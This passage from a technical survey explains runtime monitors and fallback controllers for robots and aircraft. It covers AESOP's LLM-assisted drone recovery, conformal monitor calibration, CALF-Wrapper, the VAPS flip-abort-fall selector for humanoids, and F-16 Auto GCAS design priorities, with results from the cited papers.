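The finish rate is the share of calls to a skill that end on their own, before a step limit or an interruption. Robo-COP applies the second test to every skill that an earlier update was meant to improve and that has data from at least five calls. A language model also reviews the skills that the new version was trained to improve, based on the code, logs and visual verdicts for each call. Robo-COP discards the new policy if it gets a real trial in fewer than five episodes.

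Robo-COP rejected 5 of 12 new policies in ten simulated tasks. It then succeeded in 73.8% of test runs, compared with 65.8% for a system that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every version, and 64.8% for one that never changed its policy. Part of the 9-point gain over the unchanged policy is probably due to noise or a difference in the notes the orchestrator kept, because Robo-COP also did 5.5 points better on average on the four tasks where it ended up with the original policy.

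Scoring skills separately again requires judging whether each one was completed. In Robo-COP, a call can count as finished when a completion check passes or when the arm stops moving, so a stalled arm can raise the finish rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct the reviewing model not to treat a finished call as proof of success. They also instruct it not to credit the new policy for work done by a scripted recovery, or for a success it cannot clearly attribute to that policy.

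## Keeping a fallback available while a slow model decides: AESOP

In the LADDER simulations, the clock stopped while a model was computing, so a slow verdict did not delay the robot. A delivery drone, however, keeps moving while the model computes. Suppose it is about to land and its camera shows something unfamiliar on the landing pad. A language model may be able to tell a harmless keyboard from burning debris, but it needs several seconds to answer. By then, the drone may have flown past the field where it could have landed instead.

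*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a system called AESOP. It raises an alarm within a fraction of a second, queries a language model for a response, and flies so that the possible responses stay feasible until the model returns one.

### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

The alarm measures unfamiliarity. An object detector lists what the camera sees, such as a drone on the red box. A small language model converts this list and a description of the robot's task into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. AESOP compares the embedding e with stored embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. In the simplest version, the score is

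s = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is high when nothing in the store resembles the current scene. In the main tests, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores that normal observations received when compared with the rest of the store.

After an alarm, a larger language model reasons in writing about the scene, then chooses whether the robot continues its task or goes to one of several recovery regions, such as an empty field or a car park. A robot that meets an unfamiliar but harmless object is therefore delayed but can still finish its task.

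### Why the recovery plans share their first steps

An invented example shows how the delay affects the drone's options. The drone flies at 4 m/s and can speed up or slow down at no more than 2 m/s². One landing field ends 6 m ahead and another begins 9 m ahead. The language model takes 1.5 seconds to choose between them, and the drone must stop over the chosen field within 4 seconds of the alarm, without turning back.

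| What the drone does for 1.5 seconds | Distance covered | Nearest possible stop | Farthest possible stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 6.0 m | 10.0 m | 12.1 m |
| Brakes gently (1.2 m/s²) | 4.7 m | 5.9 m | 9.9 m |
| Brakes hard (2 m/s²) | 3.8 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |

At the moment of the alarm, the drone can reach either field. If it keeps its speed, it can no longer reach the nearer one, and if it brakes hard, it can no longer reach the farther one. It may need either field, so for the first 1.5 seconds it has to brake gently to keep both within reach.

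AESOP finds such movements with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first step, and then plans again. It plans a normal path, numbered 0, and a recovery path to each region i in a set Y. For each path, x(k) is the planned state after k steps and u(k) is the command at that step. The planner minimizes the cost of the normal path, C(x⁰, u⁰), under these conditions:

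| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xⁱ(0) = current state | Every path starts where the robot is |
| xⁱ(k+1) = f(xⁱ(k), uⁱ(k)) | Every path obeys the robot's equations of motion, f |
| xⁱ(k) in X, uⁱ(k) in U | Every path respects the limits on states and commands |
| xⁱ(T+1) in Rᵢ, for i in Y | Each recovery path ends in its own region, Rᵢ |
| uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0), for i in Y | The normal path shares its first command with the recovery paths |
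| uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for k up to K, for i and j in Y | The recovery paths share their commands for the longest expected delay, K |

The plan length T must exceed K. During normal flight, the normal path must match the recovery paths for only one step, so the robot can pursue its task and still switch to a recovery path at the next step. After an alarm, AESOP fixes the set of available regions and counts K and T down. The robot still makes what progress it can, but usually slows down. When the slow model's answer arrives, the robot either returns to its task or follows the path to the chosen region.

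### The guarantee and its assumptions

If the planning problem has a solution at the start, the theorem guarantees that the robot always stays within its limits and can always reach at least one recovery region. If the language model chooses a region after an alarm, the robot is inside it T + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there.

The proof reuses the previous plan. After one step, the rest of each recovery path is still valid, and the planner can extend it by a step that stays inside the region. But the shared part is now one step shorter, so two recovery paths may no longer coincide for the full delay. This problem doesn't arise with a single path, so the theorem guarantees only one reachable region during normal flight. After an alarm, the required delay shrinks along with the shared part, so all the regions in the plan remain reachable.

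The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot can stay in a recovery region indefinitely once it gets there. A drone that has landed satisfies this, as long as the landing site stays safe.
- The equations of motion are exact, with no wind or other disturbance.
- The answer arrives within K steps. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work.

The theorem also doesn't cover the alarm or the choice of region. If the detector misses the burning debris, the drone may land on it, and if the language model chooses a crowded car park, AESOP will still take the drone there.

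### Accuracy of the alarm and the judgement

Sinha and colleagues tested the detector on written descriptions of scenes from a warehouse, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi. The air-taxi scenes were the hardest. A detector built on MPNet, a model with 110 million parameters, classified 93% of them correctly when its store of normal scenes covered nearly all normal concepts, but was less accurate when the store covered fewer. GPT-4, which did not have the store to compare with, classified 75% correctly when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned first.

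Anomalies were harder to detect from camera images. In a driving simulator, a detector based on the larger model Mistral caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, but only after the researchers had corrected the object detector's mistakes. With uncorrected descriptions, its accuracy was at best about 70%. When they removed the routes that contained anomalies from the stored data, its false alarm rate rose to 19%, even with corrected descriptions. The false alarm rate of a detector that used image embeddings reached 57%, because it also reacted to unfamiliar scenery.

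The language model also made mistakes. Given unusual air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with written reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 82% and 28%.

### Recovery in 500 simulated flights

In 500 simulated drone flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to choose a landing region. The researchers compared AESOP with two planners that flew on normally until the answer arrived.

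| Planner | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths available but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Keeping recovery paths available helped little when the planner did not account for the time the language model took to decide. In one flight, such a planner had paths to two grassy fields when the alarm sounded. The drone kept flying while the language model chose a field, could no longer reach that field once the choice was made, and crash-landed.

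AESOP's perfect score is expected, because the theorem's assumptions held in this simulation. The comparison shows how much the delay matters, but it does not test whether the language model's choices were right, because success meant reaching whichever region the model chose.

### Delays on a real drone

The hardware tests used a small drone with an Nvidia Jetson computer on board and language models in the cloud.

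| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| Planning the paths | 0.02 s |
| Object detection | 0.03 s |
| Embedding with MPNet | 0.03 s |
| Embedding with Mistral | 0.32 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s |

The alarm and the planner could comfortably run ten times a second. For the slow judgement, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the more accurate GPT-4, because GPT-4's average answer would have taken longer than the drone's 10-second plan.

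In AESOP's drone flights, K was 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of response times in 500 trial queries. About one trial query in twenty took longer, so K is not a true maximum. No answer took longer than K during the flights, but the system queried the model only occasionally. At its speed limit of 1 m/s, the drone can travel at most 4.3 m in 4.3 seconds.

The drone had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor also triggered the alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. These were demonstrations, and the paper reports no success rate. The planner's model of the drone's motion left out the extra lift near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on the blue box.

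### What it costs to keep options open

Sinha and colleagues describe AESOP's effect on flight only in words and plots, and do not report the extra flight time or energy. In a simulated flight without an alarm, AESOP interfered little and the drone reached its goal. After a false alarm, the drone slowed and descended while it waited, then continued.

How much AESOP delays the drone depends heavily on how often the detector raises an alarm. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of normal observations. At ten checks a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds on average if the checks were independent, and each one would slow the drone for about three seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Real false alarms would cluster, but a drone over unfamiliar ground could still spend much of its flight waiting. Sinha and colleagues suggest the detector could learn from the language model's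 decisions and stop flagging the same harmless object.

### Newer models and their delays

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now outdated, but newer models can still take a long time to answer. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, adapted the same two-stage design to a small harbour vessel. They tested models on 40 images with hazards such as a diver's flag or a fire. AI had added half of the hazards. GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds per answer and scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the scene. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds.

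Choosing a manoeuvre was harder than describing the hazard. The best selector, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, took 16 seconds to choose a path, and human raters considered its choice acceptable in 68% of scenes. Holding position was acceptable in 45%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty is large (52% to 80% for the selector and 31% to 60% for holding position). The vessel's fallback can be slow because a person takes over afterwards, and Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which taking over could require more than 20 seconds.

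Systems from 2026 have similar delays. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a VLM advises an urban robot within 1 to 2 seconds, and the robot gives older advice less weight. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the most successful model on a simulated drone took 5.7 seconds on average and 8.4 at most, and the drone backtracked to compensate. In *VLCP* (2026), rewriting a robot arm's control code took a median of 18.8 seconds. At 2.5 m/s, roughly the average speed in one of AESOP's simulated flights, a drone covers 14 m in 5.7 seconds and 47 m in 18.8.

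Another option is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called FORTRESS. During normal flight, a VLM occasionally marks possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, and the system stores their coordinates. A language model also lists likely dangers, such as nearby people or high temperatures. After an alarm, a conventional planner finds a path to a stored place, and a fast embedding comparison identifies areas that resemble the listed dangers.

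This removes the wait and the need to define recovery regions by hand. But a roof that was empty when the VLM marked it may be occupied later, and the accuracy of the comparison depends on the embedding model. On data from a walking robot, the best of three embedding models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and the other two reached 0.73 and 0.66. The best reasoning model queried on the spot reached 0.87.

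### Calibrating the monitor and the fallback together

AESOP's theorem does not limit how often the detector misses a hazard, but an earlier method does so for a narrower problem. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) considered an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and its estimates can fail in rain or snow.

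The method first sets the largest error that the controller can tolerate, here 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. While the error stays within these limits, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and maintains a fallback plan that works without the camera, which is to brake to a stop using only the measured speed. The monitor must raise the alarm by the time the error first exceeds the limits.

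To set the alarm threshold, the researchers record runs in which the estimates go wrong and note the monitor's score at the first excessive error in each. They use only one score per run because successive images are too closely related to count as independent evidence. With 49 such runs, an alarm set at the fourth-lowest score would have a 4 in 50 (8%) chance of missing a new fault. Conformal prediction limits missed failures here, whereas the detectors described earlier used it to limit false rejections.

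The fallback works whenever the alarm comes in time, so a limit on missed faults also limits the risk for the whole system:

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

Here δ is the chosen miss rate, n is the number of recorded faults, and D measures how much the conditions at a fault differ between calibration and use. D is zero if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller and a supervisor that knows the true error and triggers the fallback. Otherwise D is generally unknown, so the guarantee weakens by an unknown amount. The method also assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate and that disturbances stay within known limits.

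In a flight simulator, the researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. At a limit of 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose estimates stayed within tolerance. At a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

More than 80% of the stopped aircraft would have left the runway. The rest would have stayed on it despite the faulty estimates, so stopping them was unnecessary. By the definition used for robot skills, those stops are false rejections, although the monitor had correctly detected an excessive error. Unlike a robot using AESOP, the aircraft cannot return to normal operation after a stop.

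This method needs recorded examples of the fault, which are available for rain on a runway. AESOP is instead meant for hazards that nobody has recorded, so there is no data for calibrating a miss rate.

### CALF-Wrapper: limiting how often the learned policy acts

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, justify the switch without detecting anomalies. Their CALF-Wrapper combines a learned policy with a controller that is slower or less efficient but known to reach the goal. As in the Simplex architecture, the trusted controller provides the guarantee, but here it is about reaching the goal and staying there.

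The wrapper uses the learned policy's value estimate v(s), which predicts the total future reward from state s. It stores a reference value v†, which starts at the estimate for the first state. At each step outside the goal, the learned policy acts if

v(s) ≥ v† + ν

where ν is a fixed minimum improvement. The wrapper then raises v† to the new estimate. If the test fails, the learned policy may still act with probability ρₜ, which can start as high as 1 but fades towards zero over time. In all other cases, including inside the goal, the trusted controller acts.

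Suppose the estimate starts at −100, can never exceed 0, and must improve by at least 5 each time the learned policy passes the test. The policy can then pass at most 20 times. The number of random turns is also finite, because their probabilities have a finite sum. Eventually only the trusted controller acts, and it brings the system to the goal.

The theorem states that if the trusted controller approaches the goal in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, so does the combination. The value estimate must have an upper limit, which the researchers impose by capping it, but it does not have to be accurate. A second theorem gives probabilities of reaching the goal's neighbourhood by a certain time, under stronger assumptions about the controller and the value estimate.

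Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated environments, with 100 runs for each setting. The table shows results from three of these environments, using well-trained policies and a cautious setting called Guarded, which gives the learned policy most of its random turns near the start. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Learned policy: goal reached | Learned policy: reward | Trusted controller: reward | Wrapper: reward |
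|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 77% | −341 | −373 | −203 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 92% | −625 | −763 | −481 |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | 100% | −539 | −660 | −498 |

Both the trusted controller and the wrapper reached the goal in every run. The wrapper also earned more reward on average than either of its components, although the trusted controller supplied about 84% of its actions. In the fourth task, where a robot could collect treasure on the way to its goal, the wrapper's average reward was 33, compared with −30 for the trusted controller.

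The guarantee does not cover reward. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reached the goal every time under the wrapper, but its average reward was −1,889, compared with −660 for the trusted controller alone. The main theorem also does not limit how long reaching the goal can take. When the wrapper was set to rely more on the well-trained policy, the treasure robot was at its goal at the end of only 6% of runs, because the trusted controller took over too late.

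The wrapper still reached the goal despite strong random noise in the value estimate, as the theorem would suggest. Each decision took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so the wrapper avoids the delay that AESOP plans around. However, it does not check for collisions or other violations on the way to the goal, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a physical system. It also needs a controller that can reach the goal from any state the learned policy may lead to, and few robots have one for tasks such as grasping in a cluttered kitchen.

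## Choosing between continuing, aborting and falling: VAPS

CALF-Wrapper relies on a trusted controller that can always finish the task. A humanoid robot has no such backup when a flip goes wrong in midair, because no other controller can complete the flip. The robot can only choose how to come down, and it has less than a second to do so. A bad landing can cause expensive damage. At a demonstration in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026, a new Unitree humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

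*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VAPS (Viability-Aware Policy Selection), a runtime check for such movements. Most earlier safety systems switch between the normal controller and a single backup, but one backup is not enough for a flip because flips fail in stages. A robot that rotates slightly too slowly may be unable to finish the flip but still able to land on its feet. A moment later, it can only fall and choose which parts of its body hit the ground. A robot whose only backup is a protective fall gives up landings it could have made, while one whose only backup is a landing has no protection when the landing fails.

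These stages appear in simulations of a front flip on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints. The researchers randomly varied the simulated physics by the same amount as in training, and by two and four times that amount.

| Variation in the physics | Flip completed | Abort ended in a stance | Protective fall kept the head off the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
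| Twice as much | 86% | 89% | 98% |
| Four times as much | 15% | 62% | 96% |

The two backups started from states in which the flip policy would hand over control. At the highest level, the flip usually failed, but landing on the feet still worked more often than not.

### Training the backups where they take over

The flip policy imitates one recorded human flip, adapted to the robot's body. During training, an attempt ends as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording, so the policy never learns what to do after that point.

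The abort policy does not use the recording. Its training rewards an upright body with both feet on the ground. The protective-fall policy's training penalizes overloaded joints, as well as force on the head, which carries cameras, and on the hands, which are delicate and expensive.

To train both backups, Ju and colleagues ran the finished flip policy under disturbances and saved the simulator's state at many points, mostly during flight and landing. They then started the backups' training episodes from these saved states. A landing policy trained only from near-standing positions would not have been trained on states where the robot is upside down and spinning.

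Earlier work suggests that the choice of starting states in training matters. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a protective-fall policy for the same robot in two stages, first from random poses and then from states recorded in realistic falls. The head or hands hit the ground in 43% of simulated falls after the first stage and in 0.7% after the second. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training and from a more detailed model of the robot's body, also introduced in the second stage.

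### Viability under a particular policy

In control theory, a state is viable if some sequence of actions can keep the system from ever failing. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) applies this definition to simple models of running. These models have only one state variable and one action, so their viable states can be computed on a grid. A humanoid has far too many state variables and actions for this method. The definition is also too broad for a runtime check, because an action that could save the robot is useless if none of the robot's policies would choose it.

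VAPS therefore defines viability separately for each policy i and over a limited time:

Vᵢ(s) = probability of no fall within the next H steps if policy i runs from state s

The researchers used H = 50, which is one second at 50 steps per second. The robot has fallen if any part of it other than its feet touches the ground. Straying from the recorded flip does not count as a fall, because the robot often strays and still lands.

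The researchers generated training labels in simulation, where they could reload the same state and try each policy, which is impossible on a real robot. The label is 1 if the robot goes a full second without falling and 0 otherwise. The same state can therefore be labelled 0 for the flip policy and 1 for the abort policy.

A small neural network for each of these two policies learns to predict the labels from the robot's last 20 sensor readings. The protective fall has no predictor because it is the last resort. Ju and colleagues report that training the predictors on states like those encountered in use affected the switching decisions more than network type, history length and sensor choice combined.

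### The selection rule

At every step, VAPS chooses the policy that gives up least of the task and still appears viable:

1. Continue the flip if its estimated viability is above 0.2.
2. Otherwise, abort if the abort policy's estimated viability is above 0.87.
3. Otherwise, use the protective fall.

The robot can move down this list during a flip but never back up. In the invented example below, the robot starts a flip but leaves the ground with too little rotation.

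| Time after take-off | Viability of the flip | Viability of the abort | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.95 | Not needed | Flip |
| 0.20 s | 0.55 | Not needed | Flip |
| 0.26 s | 0.15 | 0.92 | Abort |
| 0.40 s | No longer used | 0.90 | Abort |
| 0.46 s | No longer used | 0.70 | Protective fall |
| 0.50 s | No longer used | 0.95 | Protective fall |

At 0.20 seconds, the flip has a 45% chance of ending in a fall, but VAPS lets it continue because stopping would certainly lose the flip. At 0.26 seconds, the flip's viability is below its threshold and the abort's viability is above its own, so the robot aborts the flip and tries to land. When the landing starts to go wrong at 0.46 seconds, the protective fall takes over, and the better estimate at 0.50 seconds comes too late to change that.

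VAPS checks the flip first, which avoids a problem with systems that check only whether the robot can stop. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses between stopping upright and letting the robot fall with its joints damped. They acknowledge that a robot may be unable to stop now but able to stop later if it first continues its movement. A robot that is upside down in a good flip may be in this state, and VAPS would let it continue.

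VAPS continues the flip until its viability is low, without comparing aborting now with aborting a moment later. Unlike AESOP, it does not plan to keep a fallback reachable until then.

### Earlier warnings than SafeFall

SafeFall has one fallback and one predictor, which learns from runs that end in a fall. In the version that Meng and colleagues highlight, the first two-thirds of each run count as safe and the last 0.2 seconds before impact as falling, and training skips the ambiguous part between them. The predictor wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states and gave an average lead time of 0.41 seconds. At 50 checks a second, that error rate could produce a false alarm as often as every 33 seconds. The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed a real robot gently enough for it to recover.

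Ju and colleagues retrained predictors of this type on their own flips, using four different lengths for the period labelled as falling. They set every threshold to falsely reject at most 1% of stable runs.

| Predictor | Falls detected | False rejections per run | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFall type, last 0.1 s | 85.8% | 0.4% | 0.205 s |
| SafeFall type, last 0.2 s | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.259 s |
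| SafeFall type, last 0.5 s | 84.2% | 0.4% | 0.316 s |
| SafeFall type, last 1 s | 79.2% | 0.4% | 0.281 s |
| VAPS | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.416 s |

The longer lead time of VAPS is a more convincing advantage than its better detection. VAPS gave a tenth of a second more warning than the best alternative, which is five more control steps to prepare a landing. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 24 falls and 56 stable runs for each of five training repetitions. In a test of that size, VAPS would have caught 22 falls and the best alternative between 20 and 21, a difference of only one or two falls. The false-rejection rate of 0.0% is also uncertain, since even a true rate of 5% could produce no false rejections in 56 runs.

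### Fewer head strikes, at the cost of some flips

The researchers then ran the complete system on the simulated G1 with random disturbances strong enough to make the flip policy fail often. They compared it with versions that had only one backup and with a version that chose a backup once and kept to it.

| Version | Flip completed | Stayed on its feet without completing the flip | Fell | Head contact | Hand contact |
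|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 0% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 36.6% |
| Abort as the only backup | 59.6% | 33.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Protective fall as the only backup | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Both backups, chosen once | 59.6% | 14.2% | 26.2% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Full VAPS | 59.6% | 14.3% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

All four versions with a backup use the same alarm, so they complete the same share of flips. Full VAPS reduced head contact from 27.7% to 1.6% of runs. In runs that ended in a fall, it cut the average peak force on the head from 955 to 29 newtons. The protective fall mostly moves the impact to sturdier parts of the robot. The median peak force on the whole body, excluding the feet, dropped only from 2,125 to 1,836 newtons.

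Ju and colleagues conclude that VAPS keeps the benefits of both backups. According to the table, however, in 1,000 flips full VAPS would fall 187 more times than the version that always tries to land, with 34 fewer head contacts and 14 more hand contacts. The extra falls are probably due to the high threshold for the abort policy. The robot falls on purpose even when an abort has an estimated 80% chance of landing it on its feet. The reported false-rejection rate covers only the flip policy, so it leaves out cases where the robot rejects an abort that would have succeeded. Whether these rejections are worthwhile depends on how much worse an uncontrolled fall is than a controlled one. The paper does not report results for other abort thresholds.

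The first column shows the false rejections of the flip policy itself. Success fell by 2.5 percentage points, which means that VAPS interrupted about 4% of the flips that would have succeeded. With only the protective fall available, the fall rate is 2.5 points higher than with the flip policy alone, so each wrongly interrupted flip became an unnecessary fall.

The 4% is well above the 1% limit used to set the threshold. One possible reason is that the disturbances produced more flips that wobbled badly but still landed. Another is that the threshold came from too few stable runs to measure a 1% rate reliably.

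### Measuring harm avoided

VAPS cannot complete more flips than the flip policy alone at any threshold, because neither backup can finish a flip. The fallback's success rate in the break-even formula is therefore always zero, so correct alarms do not raise task success and false alarms lower it.

This is different when a backup can hand control back. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a fast four-legged robot a recovery policy that steers it away from an obstacle and then lets it keep running. In simulation, collisions fell from 21.7% to 5.7% of runs, while success changed from 77.3% to 79.1%, a difference well within the variation between training repetitions. But the robot ran more slowly, and the share of runs that reached the time limit rose from 1% to 15%.

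With VAPS, the G1 would complete 25 fewer flips in every 1,000, but it would also have 261 fewer head contacts, 278 fewer hand contacts and 118 fewer falls. That is about ten head contacts avoided for each completed flip lost. A research team that has to replace a camera after a bad landing would probably accept that trade-off, but a team in a competition might not.

Results were similar in simulation for a side flip on another humanoid, the LimX Oli. Success dropped from 80.7% to 79.2%, head contact from 15.5% to 1.1% and falls from 19.3% to 9.1%. This is again about ten head contacts avoided for each successful flip lost.

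VAPS offers a worse trade-off as the flip policy improves. When the physics varied as much as in training, the G1 completed every flip without touching its head or hands to the ground, so VAPS had no damage to prevent, and any false rejection would have prevented a successful flip without any benefit.

These measures also cover only damage to the robot, and the simulations contained no bystanders. A robot that falls or staggers may hit someone nearby. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes a Unitree robot that struck a boy in the face at a show in March.

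### Moving the threshold

Raising the flip policy's threshold makes VAPS intervene earlier, which gives the abort policy more time but interrupts more good flips. The paper's trade-off curve gives roughly these results for the G1.

| Threshold for continuing the flip | Flip completed | Head contact |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 62.1% | 27.7% |
| 0.01 | About 62% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 59.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | About 55% | 1.1% |

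Most of the benefit comes with almost no loss of completed flips. With a threshold of 0.01, VAPS intervenes only when a fall looks nearly certain, but this already prevents more than four-fifths of the head contacts. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.2 loses about 24 completed flips per 1,000 and avoids 30 head contacts, or about one per lost flip. Raising it further to 0.5 loses about 46 more flips and avoids about five more head contacts. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the paper also describes head contact at this end of the curve as about 2%. The average of ten head contacts avoided per lost flip is therefore a poor guide to whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile.

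Checks on emergency stops involve a similar trade-off. Long and colleagues tested several rules on 16,161 simulated stops, of which 797 ended in a fall. A lenient rule approved 153 of the stops that ended in a fall and rejected 377 that would have worked. Their strictest rule approved only 31 of the falls but rejected 1,491 good stops, almost one in ten. In those 1,491 cases, the robot would have gone to the ground when it could have stood still.

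*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also labels states by replaying them in simulation under the fallback. At one threshold, its monitor correctly classified about 94% of both the safe and the unsafe simulated states. Another setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe states but accepted only 62% of the safe ones. With data from a real robot, the monitor caught 94% of the unsafe states and accepted 70% of the safe ones.

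### Replacing the system with one network

VAPS needs three policies, two predictors and a switching rule, so Ju and colleagues tested whether a single network could do the same job. In one approach, they trained the flip policy with added penalties for damage. The best version completed 61.9% of flips, but the robot still hit its head in 24.0% of runs. When they increased the penalties further, training failed.

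Another approach trained one network to imitate the whole system. Its teacher tried each policy from the moment of the alarm and demonstrated one that worked, so it made better choices than VAPS. The basic student completed 57.4% of flips, with head contact in 23.1%. Adding more examples of protective falls, including some from situations caused by the student's own actions, reduced head contact to 10.1% but also lowered completed flips to 56.3%. Versions with memory did no better. The researchers concluded that the students had partly learned how to protect the head but not when to start.

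These results cover one robot and one flip, and a different training method might do better. In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy that follows martial-arts movements, gets up after a fall and resumes the movement. It completed all six simulated trials of each movement tested, including a backflip, and took an average of 0.7 seconds to stand up after a fall. Unlike VAPS, this policy can return to its task, but Lei and colleagues timed only its recovery from the ground and did not measure damage from the fall. They also note that getting up so quickly increases the stress on the motors and the risk to people nearby.

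Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to replace the flip policy, since only its predictor needs retraining. The researchers trained a new flip policy from scratch and tested VAPS on 16 saved versions, from early to late in training. VAPS protected the head throughout while largely preserving each version's success rate. Its most practical use may be with partly trained policies, because there are more falls to prevent.

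### Trials on a real robot

The first test of the flip predictor used 13 side flips by a real LimX Oli. The predictor correctly classified all eight successes and all five failures, and its alarms came an average of 0.54 seconds before the simulation would have ended the run. Eight successes are too few to establish a low false-rejection rate, because a predictor that wrongly rejected a fifth of good flips would still have a 17% chance of accepting all eight.

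They also triggered each backup by hand mid-flip. The abort policy returned the robot to a stance in 17 of 19 trials. The protective fall kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16. This success rate was lower than in simulation, but the simulated rate counted only the head.

For the 18 trials of the full system, the researchers raised the flip threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 so that the backups would take over more often.

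| Sequence of policies | Trials | Last policy achieved its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 2 | 2 |
| Flip, then abort | 10 | 9 |
| Flip, then abort, then protective fall | 4 | 3 |
| Flip, then protective fall | 2 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 15 |

A trial counted as one of the 15 successes out of 18 if the last policy did its job, so a successful protective fall counted as much as a completed flip. The robot completed only two flips. Some trials included deliberate disturbances, and the number of the 16 interrupted flips that would have succeeded is unknown, because a real robot cannot return to the moment of the alarm and continue.

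## Fallback controllers in service: fighter aircraft and production cars

VAPS has had only 18 full trials on a real robot, but the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with an automatic fallback since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, so its record is evidence about when to switch to a fallback, but not about how to monitor a learned policy.

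### Recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS determines when to act by predicting its own recovery, as Skoog (2009) describes in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The system scans a digital terrain map and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a side-on profile. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. If that path comes too close to the profile, allowing for errors in the map and the prediction, the autopilot carries out the recovery.

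In a hypothetical example, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s loses 125 m of height every second. A one-second roll therefore uses 125 m. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards, so levelling out uses roughly another 210 m. The recovery needs about 335 m in total, so at 840 m above flat ground it can wait another four seconds, but at 340 m it has to start at once.

Skoog calls this remaining wait the available reaction time. It is a better measure than height because it accounts for the aircraft's dive angle, speed and performance. The flight-test plan began with recoveries that had at least four seconds to spare and worked down to 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS tracks how long its fallback will still work, whereas VAPS abandons a flip when the flip itself is likely to fail.

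### Why avoiding interference comes first

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early recovery would spoil their missions. Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first criterion, the system manoeuvres only if the manoeuvre is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The designers therefore accepted some missed failures to avoid harmful or unwanted recoveries. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

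FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives a practical reason for this order. Pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. Repeated unwanted recoveries could also distract or disorient them.

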